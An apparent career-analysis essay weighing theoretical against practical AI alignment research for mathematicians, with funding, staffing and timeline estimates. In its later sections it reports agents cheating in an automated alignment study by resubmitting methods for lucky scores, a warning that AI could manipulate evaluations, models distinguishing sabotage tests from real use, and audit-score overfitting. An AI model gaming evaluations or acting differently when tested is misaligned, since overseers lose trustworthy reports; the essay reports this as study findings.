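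Researchers could also test the theory's predictions. The story of the security guard whose interviewer reads its code suggests that an agent trained with random exploration will overrate actions that go unpunished only because nobody could foresee them. To check this, researchers could train a model against a second model that sees the first one's policy, and vary how often the first one explores. Finding the predicted error where specialists in reinforcement learning had not expected it would be evidence for the theory's usefulness. If the model learned to behave sensibly anyway, the theory would not describe the agents people actually build.

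A similar test for logical induction would let simple trading programs bet against a language model's probabilities for mathematical claims it has not yet seen proved. Steady profits for the traders would expose a flaw in the model's reasoning, although a finite experiment can't show that a model meets a criterion about its behaviour in the limit. Training the model to remove the flaw might also improve its judgement on claims the traders never bet on, in which case the theory would have led to a useful method.

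Evidence that these theorems don't help with trained systems is harder to collect, because the lack of applications since 2016 may only mean that few people looked for any. The evidence would be much stronger if well-staffed teams tried to derive methods for trained networks from these theories, and researchers who relied on experiments alone kept finding the same faults sooner.

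## Which of these approaches are neglected

A problem is neglected if it could make good use of many more people or much more money than it has, so even a field with thousands of researchers can be neglected. Few people have tried to apply logical induction or decision theory to trained networks, but this work is neglected only if more people or money would help.

Neglectedness is also separate from importance (how much good a complete solution would do) and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). A formal definition of deception would be very important for alignment, but extra work on it might make no progress. Formalizing a known theorem in Lean is now highly tractable, though for most theorems this would do nothing for alignment.

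### The value of one more researcher

Anyone deciding what to work on or fund needs to know how much one more researcher would add, and the total value of a field is a poor guide to that. For example, every plan for verified AI depends on proofs, but a mathematician who joins a well-funded company to write them may add very little, because the company would otherwise have hired someone else or left the work to its AI agents.

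A simple model shows how the three factors combine. Let $V$ be the value of solving a problem and $N$ the number of people working on it, and suppose that progress is $k \ln N$, so that every doubling of the field brings the same amount. One more person then adds about

$$V \times k \times \frac{1}{N},$$

where $V$ stands for importance, $k$ for tractability and $1/N$ for neglectedness. If 5 people work on one problem and 500 on another that is equally important and tractable, a newcomer adds about 91 times as much to the first. The model probably exaggerates the advantage of very small fields, where a researcher may have no colleagues to catch mistakes or build on the results.

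### When a field is empty for a good reason

A field may be empty because capable people looked at it and concluded that it wouldn't work. How much this should worry a newcomer depends on how often people overlook good ideas. Suppose a field has a 50% chance of being worthwhile before we learn that it is empty, and four in five worthless fields stay empty. If one in five worthwhile fields also stays empty, learning that the field is empty lowers the chance to 20%. That divides the expected value of joining by 2.5, which is small beside a 91-fold advantage. But if only one in 200 worthwhile fields stays empty, the chance falls to about 0.6%, which cancels nearly all of the advantage.

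The reasons people stayed away therefore matter. Companies sell no product that depends on logical counterfactuals, so their absence is weak evidence about whether the subject would help with alignment. MIRI scaled back its research mainly because it expected to run out of time, which is also weak evidence about what the research could achieve with more time. The doubts of the computer scientists who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy are stronger evidence, because most of them had understood the work. Anyone could also have tried to build a practical version of logical induction in the past ten years, and the lack of one may mean that people considered it and saw no way to make it fast enough.

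### Counting people

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the year to 30 November 2025, has the best available head count. It lists more than 500 full-time staff for iterative alignment, the standard practice of adjusting a model until its outputs improve. It lists 1 to 10 people for heuristic estimates, the main work of the Alignment Research Center, and 1 to 10 for research on whether agents can trust their successors. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has 3 people. About 10 work on theory for aligning several AI systems at once, which includes Oesterheld and Conitzer's work on program games.

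These four groups total between 15 and 33 people. That excludes agent foundations in general, for which Arb Research names eight people, including Demski, Eisenstat and Altair, but gives no estimate. Adding all eight would count some people twice, such as Demski, who also appears under trust in successors. Even with them, the total is unlikely to reach a tenth of the staff on iterative alignment.

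The figures are rough because the reviewers are not specialists in most of the subjects, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a researcher at AE Studio reports that the entry on his company's work listed three titles and a critique that did not exist. He suspected that a language model had invented them. The entries on mathematical theory may be more reliable, because the reviewers thank Kosoy, Oesterheld and Ammann for their help. Even an error of a factor of two would not change the comparison with iterative alignment.

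### Counting money

Funding figures are harder to find, but two British public programmes publish theirs. ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched a fund for alignment research in 2025. Its first round provides more than £27 million for over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the year before the launch, about a third of the new fund's size.

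Demand far exceeded the money available. UK AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have taken about £18 million more, assuming they cost as much on average as the winners. Some of them presumably failed on quality, so this is only a rough guide to how much more money alignment research could have used. The future of the fund is unclear. In February 2026, a second round was due to open, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI now considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

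The table lists these figures alongside the groups doing the work. Arb Research estimated all the numbers of people, and a blank cell means the figure is unknown, not zero.

| Approach | Main groups | People (estimated) | Money | Direction of change | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof automation | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Harmonic, Axiom Math | | $200 million for Axiom in one funding round | Growing fast | People to check that formal statements mean what they should |
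| Software verification | Microsoft, Amazon, start-ups such as Logical Intelligence, ARIA's teams | | Part of ARIA's £59 million | Growing | Specifications for software that has no official standard |
| Network verification | University groups, including Illinois and Stony Brook | | | Better tools | Properties worth proving about language models |
| Specification and world-modelling | ARIA's teams, LawZero, Atlas Computing | 10–100 on guaranteed safe AI as a whole; 1–10 on Scientist AI | Part of ARIA's £59 million | ARIA's funding ends in 2027 | Usable definitions of harm, and models of people |
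| Logical uncertainty and heuristic estimates | Alignment Research Center, Kosoy's group | 1–10 on heuristic estimates; 3 on Kosoy's agenda | | Progress on heuristic estimates, little on logical induction | Methods that work on trained networks |
| Decision theory | Oesterheld and Conitzer's group, Demski, Dovetail | 1–10 on trust in successors; 10 on theory for several AI systems | | Smaller at MIRI, continuing elsewhere | A general account of logical counterfactuals |

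The first three rows have no head count because Arb Research covers only work aimed at AI safety and has no separate entries for these subjects. Many more people use formal verification for other reasons, including chip designers, who routinely check their designs with it. Their tools may also help with alignment, so counting only alignment researchers would make these fields look smaller than they are.

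Head counts are also becoming a worse measure of effort. A team at Stony Brook built a leading network verifier in two months with Claude Code, so one more engineer building a similar tool adds less than one would expect from the work such tools used to take.

### Private money for proof automation

Proof automation now clearly attracts venture capital and the efforts of AI companies, while specification, logical uncertainty and decision theory are commonly thought not to. Carina Hong founded Axiom Math in March 2025. Mehta reports that the company raised $200 million a year later in a round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, and describes it as a $1.6 billion start-up. That round is larger than ARIA's whole programme and UK AISI's first round of grants combined. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also work on proofs, though how much they spend on them is not public.

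Axiom wants to sell more than mathematics. It expects AI agents to write much of the world's software and wants them to build on verified code. Ashvin Swaminathan, a member of its technical staff, told Mehta that mathematics is the place to start and that the skill transfers. If he is right, alignment researchers will get much better tools for writing and checking proofs without paying to develop them.

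Axiom's work on the Stacks Project shows how quickly a gap can close. Swaminathan described algebraic geometry as a "huge black hole" in formalised mathematics, because researchers who wanted to check new results had little to build on. Axiom filled much of that gap within 20 months of being founded. Someone who had decided in early 2025 to spend ten years formalising the subject would have chosen a problem that soon stopped being neglected.

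Some work close to proof automation, such as checking the proof checkers themselves, may still be short of people. Individual researchers and a security firm found the 2026 bugs in Lean and its checkers. Companies that sell proofs have a reason to pay for better checking, but each also benefits if somebody else pays. Nobody has counted the people who do this work full time, so the evidence that it is neglected is only suggestive.

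### Specifying software and specifying harm

Specification is less neglected than the popular view suggests. Lahiri works on it at Microsoft, and start-ups that want to sell verified software need to find out what their customers want it to do. ARIA funds it directly. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme therefore covers tools that help people state their requirements and tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and awkward cases. It also covers how groups that disagree about acceptable risks can settle on one specification.

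But a newcomer can't count on funding from ARIA. By May 2026 the programme had committed all its money for tools, including this work on specifications. It still had some for applications, initially in cybersecurity, and Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for such projects in 2027.

Specifying harm to people is much more neglected than specifying software. ARIA's list of possible applications ranges from cryptographic libraries to epidemics and clinical trials, but includes nothing on how an AI system might manipulate someone. No obvious customer would pay for a formal definition of manipulation. The closest alternative is Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's plan for AI systems that model the world without pursuing goals of their own. These systems could check the actions other AI systems propose. The project has several large charitable funders, including the Gates Foundation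 and Schmidt Sciences, but Arb Research estimates that it has only 1 to 10 staff.

The objection about empty fields is also strongest here. People may have avoided the problem because they can't see how to start. If so, very few people could work on it productively until someone finds a tractable piece, such as a definition of one narrow kind of manipulation that researchers could compare with people's judgements.

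### Logical uncertainty and decision theory

The popular view is closer to the truth for these two subjects, since neither seems to have attracted venture capital. AI companies contribute a little. Arb Research lists Google DeepMind among the funders of theory for several AI systems, along with charities such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Anthropic has published *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, which addresses the same practical problem as heuristic estimates but extrapolates from samples instead of analysing the weights.

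Companies also pay for theory indirectly through UK AISI's fund. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are also partners. UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". The call for applications, reproduced in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, ranks its priorities from most theoretical to most empirical. Information theory and cryptography come first, followed by computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory.

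This list suits some of the researchers in the table better than others. Kosoy's agenda is a form of learning theory, and UK AISI is one of its funders. Program games fall under game theory. A proposal on logical counterfactuals or the trust between an agent and its successor has no obvious place on the list, although a referee might accept it under another heading. UK AISI's own theorists mostly work on something else, which Arb Research calls asymptotic guarantees. They try to prove that a safety method such as debate between AI systems would work given enough data, training and computing power. The 5 to 10 people doing this work chose it partly because they think full formal verification may be too hard.

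Research on heuristic estimates depends heavily on one organisation, the Alignment Research Center. It expects to keep working on such theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about solving them or grows enough to branch out. If it became more pessimistic, most of the field could disappear at once, much as agent foundations shrank when MIRI turned to policy. A few outsiders have begun to contribute, including John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who have written about one of the center's conjectures using wide random networks. A second group with its own funding would probably add more here than the same number of people would in proof automation, and its work would be easy to judge.

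### Critch's ratings from 2020

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave agent foundations the highest neglect score of ten research areas in each year he rated: 9 out of 10 for 2015, 8 for 2020 and a forecast of 7 for 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. He estimated that about half of the world's progress in agent foundations came from MIRI, and named Vincent Conitzer's group at Duke and Joe Halpern's at Cornell as the other main sources of good work.

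Critch did not conclude that people should rush into the area. He gave it only 3 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing an AI catastrophe, partly because a better understanding of decisions could also help people build harmful systems. He thought work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, and he gave the area 8 out of 10 for educational value, the top score. He gave interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, 8 for helpfulness and 6 for neglect in 2020, but expected its neglect to fall to 2 by 2030. That forecast looks good so far, since Arb Research estimates that 50 to 100 people work on just one branch of the subject, monitoring concepts inside models.

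Critch's forecast for agent foundations is harder to judge. MIRI no longer puts research first, Conitzer has moved to Carnegie Mellon, and newer groups such as Dovetail are small, so the area may well have fewer researchers than it did in 2020. But Critch's neglect scores measure whether an area has made enough technical progress, not how many people work in it. By that measure, AI systems like those that wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' proofs about FairBot could make the area less neglected without new researchers, at least on problems that someone has already stated precisely.

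## Theory or practical work for a researcher strong in mathematics

A mathematician who wants to work on alignment needs to know which fields are short of people, how soon her results have to be useful, how quickly she would find out if she were wrong, what kind of work suits her, and which parts of the job AI systems will soon do on their own.

### The case for theory

Resolution makes the fullest current case for theory. It is a new nonprofit founded by researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies pure mathematics to neural networks. It argues that AI companies' safety methods work for now but give little insight into when they will fail. Developers can watch a model in training and in tests, but they most need to know how it will behave on long tasks in the world, where waiting for a failure could be disastrous. Theory might give them the reason they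 need to expect good behaviour to carry over. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, according to Reed's summary of an interview recorded in June 2026. If he is right, experience with today's models may be a poor guide to later ones.

Some of the theorems Resolution wants to prove are asymptotic guarantees that a training method is safe given enough data and training. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement-learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks. It plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, then change how developers train models so that the assumptions come closer to being true.

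Few people have the skills for theoretical work, and Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how fast funders can spend their money. A theorem also stays true when developers replace a model, while a fix for one model's faults may not work on its successor. However, the theorem may have no use. Resolution admits that all its projects could fail, and that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies train their largest models.

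Money is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says that $108 million of the grant is certain and the rest depends on its hiring and computing needs. (Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy.) Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, more than the 15 to 33 people Arb Research counted across four theoretical fields, though some of Resolution's staff will run experiments.

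### The case for practical projects

Dalrymple, who designed the gatekeeper, moved towards practical work. He told ARIA in 2025 that his programme had to have an effect sooner because he now expected AI to change society sooner. He also said that feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical systems. A team can test a verified firewall by attacking it as soon as it runs, but might wait years for permission to connect a new controller to a power grid.

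Faster feedback also makes work easier to judge. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Working with real models reveals facts that nobody would derive from axioms. For example, UK AISI had to run its sabotage tests and check in order to learn that some Claude models could distinguish the tests from real use.

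But a quick experiment may measure the wrong thing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers can't safely test whether a very capable system is aligned by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to use indirect measures, such as scores on honesty tests, and judge what these imply. An experiment can show within an hour that a score has risen without showing that the model has become more honest.

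Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But suppose half of each test's 10% comes from one shared assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that all three miss the flaw is then about 5%, or 50 times as high. Bowkis and colleagues worry that researchers will misjudge such connections and become far too confident, even if they report every experiment correctly. Practical researchers therefore already face the mathematical problem of working out how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

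### Work that uses both

Someone strong in mathematics can find work between pure theory and fine-tuning models. Heuristic estimates, for example, require new mathematics, but anyone can check them against a large sample. Building verification tools offers even faster feedback, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt. Dalrymple adds that a trusted kernel would be harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of test cases. The drawback is that AI agents are already good at writing verification tools.

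Learning theory also suits a researcher strong in mathematics. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which studies how the many weight settings that fit the data equally well affect what a network learns. Resolution expects this work to show when during training developers could best influence a model's behaviour. Developers would still need to work out what behaviour to aim for, so Resolution wants to combine it with research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

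Resolution gives the example of debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Theorists can prove that honest argument is an equilibrium, meaning neither side would gain by changing its strategy. But training may never reach that equilibrium. In rock–paper–scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Two players who always switch to whatever beats the other's last move will never settle there, because they keep cycling through the moves. A mathematician could study which training methods avoid such cycles, and an experimenter could check the answer on small models.

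Resolution says that alternating between theory and experiment gives researchers two different ways to reject bad ideas. This is a good reason for a mathematician to prefer problems that allow both, unless she has a strong idea in pure theory.

### How much time is left

Theory usually takes longer than practical work to produce useful results, so its value depends on how soon very capable AI systems arrive. Forecasts made in 2026 range from a few years to several decades. Resolution treats the arrival of superintelligence within two to three years as a serious possibility. In 2023, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was nine years, which would leave about six from now.

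An invented model shows how much this matters. Suppose practical work yields 1 unit of benefit a year. Theory yields nothing for 4 years, and then has a one-half chance of yielding 4 units a year for as long as the time lasts. If $T$ years remain, practical work yields $T$ units. For $T$ above 4, theory yields on average

$$\tfrac12 \times 4 \times (T-4) = 2(T-4).$$

This is more than $T$ only if $T$ is more than 8. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

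| Assumptions | Theory yields more if |
|---|---|
| Original | More than 8 years remain |
| AI halves the delay to 2 years | More than 4 years remain |
| The chance of success is one quarter | Never |
| After 2 years the researcher learns whether the theory will succeed, and switches to practical work if not | More than 6 years remain |
| AI halves the delay and also doubles the output of practical work | Never |

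With a one-quarter chance of success, theory yields an average of 1 unit a year after the delay, the same as practical work, so it never makes up for the 4 lost years. Theory doesn't catch up in the last row either, because practical work then yields 2 units a year. AI therefore strengthens the case for theory only if it speeds up theory more than it speeds up practical work.

Uncertainty about the time left can also favour theory. Suppose 3 years and 15 years are equally likely. Practical work yields 9 units on average. Theory yields nothing in the first case and 22 units in the second, or 11 on average. A mathematician might therefore reasonably choose theory even if she thinks it has a 50% chance of coming too late.

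The numbers are made up, and the model leaves out a lot, including the possibility that practical work gives theorists more time. But it shows that a theorist gains a lot from finding out early whether her idea will work. In the model, finding out after 2 years reduces the time she needs from 8 years to 6, which is another reason to prefer theoretical problems that experiments can test.

### What AI systems already do unaided

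AI systems can now settle research-level questions in mathematics. Resolution cites an AI system's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, describes a more controlled test in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). In the second round of the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Experts refereed the answers of four AI systems and found that seven of the problems had at least one solution needing no more than minor revisions. The computing cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

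Translating proofs into a form that software can check has become much faster too. The Indian Express reports that formalising Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. Anthropic says Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Practical alignment research is no safer from automation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its partners, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one alignment failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour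 and received a score.

An evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean as the score. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would score zero, while one that closed 20% on all three would score 0.2. Agents therefore had to improve results on every benchmark. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

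For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing a method. The agents found a better method for each of the seven failures that the researchers addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

The contest was unfair to the researchers because they could not revise their methods after seeing the results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. But they also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, and those runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This is stronger evidence that the agents didn't need people's ideas for this kind of task.

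They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Claude Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the score may overstate how aligned the model became.

Monitors caught 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an AI system that pursued reward more strongly might manipulate the evaluation itself.

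The study covered only failures that someone had already defined and built tests for. First Proof likewise supplied precisely stated problems. Both theory and practical work contain many tasks with a clear test of success, which Bowkis and colleagues call "crisp". A mathematician who is best at proving other people's conjectures therefore faces much the same competition as an engineer who is best at raising benchmark scores.

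### What is left to people

Research also involves deciding what to prove and understanding the result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) divides research into discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. The AI systems in the paper target only problem solving and verification.

Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says AI systems don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. In alignment, this judgement includes choosing specifications and tests. Chen and colleagues found that when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so somebody had to choose several benchmarks that measured the same failure in different ways. They think people should make this choice, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine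 those methods. If the failure had been so new or rare that nobody had built a benchmark for it, the agents would have had nothing to optimise for.

Somebody also has to decide which theorem is worth proving. OpenAI's *Terence Tao AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026) reports that in March Tao saw the ability to choose the right problem, design the workflow and check the result as the skill becoming scarce. By September he was worried about the supply of problems. Willison (2026) quotes him saying that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. In a lecture on 9 October, Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which help mathematicians explore but are not their destination. He argued that further "blind optimization" of problem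 solving alone now harms mathematics.

His worry applies only partly to alignment, because people there need the answers themselves and not just what they would learn by looking for them. Alignment also has plenty of open problems, but few are precisely stated. A mathematician who turned a vague concern into a well-posed problem could now hand much of the remaining work to AI systems.

Understanding proofs matters in both fields. Tao says a proof has to go through five stages: someone finds it, checks it, explains it, persuades other mathematicians to use it, and works it into the standard theory. AI systems have sped up the first two so much that he expects a backlog of proofs that haven't gone through the other three. He proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if software has verified the proof. He also warns that AI-written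 proofs can be too polished. Human writers tend to leave signs of what they found difficult, so readers know where to slow down.

Terence Tao said at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that engineers and physicists use textbooks, not the latest papers (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). The same would be true of AI developers. Suppose an AI system produced a million-line proof that a training method is safe. Developers could rely on it only if someone could explain its assumptions to them and how they might accidentally break them.

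Others agree that people's role in mathematics is shifting towards understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, expects conceptual insight, problem framing and creative judgement to become more valuable as AI takes over routine tasks.

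These skills may not stay scarce for long. *Mathematics is not rational really* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers imagining an AI system that reads the literature, finds its own problems and solves them, leaving people nothing to take credit for. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a test of a similar ability, suggested by the number theorist Peter Sarnak. An AI system would have to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from an elementary statement of it, without the theory that mathematicians have built around it. Success would suggest that AI systems can invent the concepts a proof needs.

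People aren't necessarily good at these judgements either. Bowkis and colleagues point out how long physicists took to abandon the ether. In alignment, a mistake like that could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone corrected the mistake. Training AI systems on human approval would not help, since it would teach them to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. A mathematician who could find ways to check such judgements would be useful to both theorists and practical researchers, and would stay useful for longer than one who could only prove theorems faster.

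### Trying the work

Few people can tell in advance whether they would enjoy months of theory without a result, or weeks of small experiments that mostly fail. A mathematician could find out fairly cheaply by trying each kind of work:

1. **An experiment, for about a week.** Choose one of the failures Chen and colleagues studied and spend eight hours devising a method to reduce it, as their participants did. Then train a small model and score it, using their public code. The study allowed about half an hour on one high-end graphics processor for each attempt. Spend the remaining days improving the method, which the participants couldn't do.
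2. **A definition, for two weeks.** Try to define one narrow kind of manipulation. Ask an AI system for cases that fit the definition but seem harmless, and for manipulative cases that don't fit. Revise the definition, then look for a theorem that would help a developer if it were true.
3. **An estimate, for a month.** Enter the Alignment Research Center's contest on random networks, or try to reproduce one of its results. This requires both a mathematical idea and a program that beats sampling.
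4. **An explanation, for a few days.** Tao says the Erdős problems database contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has vouched for. Choose one, work out whether it is right, and give a talk on it to people who know the subject.

What she wants to do next matters more than the results. She may be suited to theory if she wants to keep repairing a broken definition, but probably not if she would rather run another experiment. It also helps to ask a researcher in each field to review the work, since a beginner may mistake fluent AI output for her own progress.

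Several of these projects are open to anyone. Tao also recommends Mathlib, the First Proof project and a public database of mathematical constants, where people can try to improve the best known values. These projects build useful skills, though most of the work is not directly related to alignment.

Someone with research experience could apply to Resolution, which is hiring theorists, experimenters and engineers. It doesn't plan to recruit people who need substantial mentoring, and admits this may reduce opportunities for them. They would do better to start with a mentored programme, such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with alignment researchers, or the Anthropic Fellows Program, where Chen worked on the August study. Resolution also plans to give a small part of its grant to outside researchers, which could suit a mathematician who wants to try alignment research without leaving her university.
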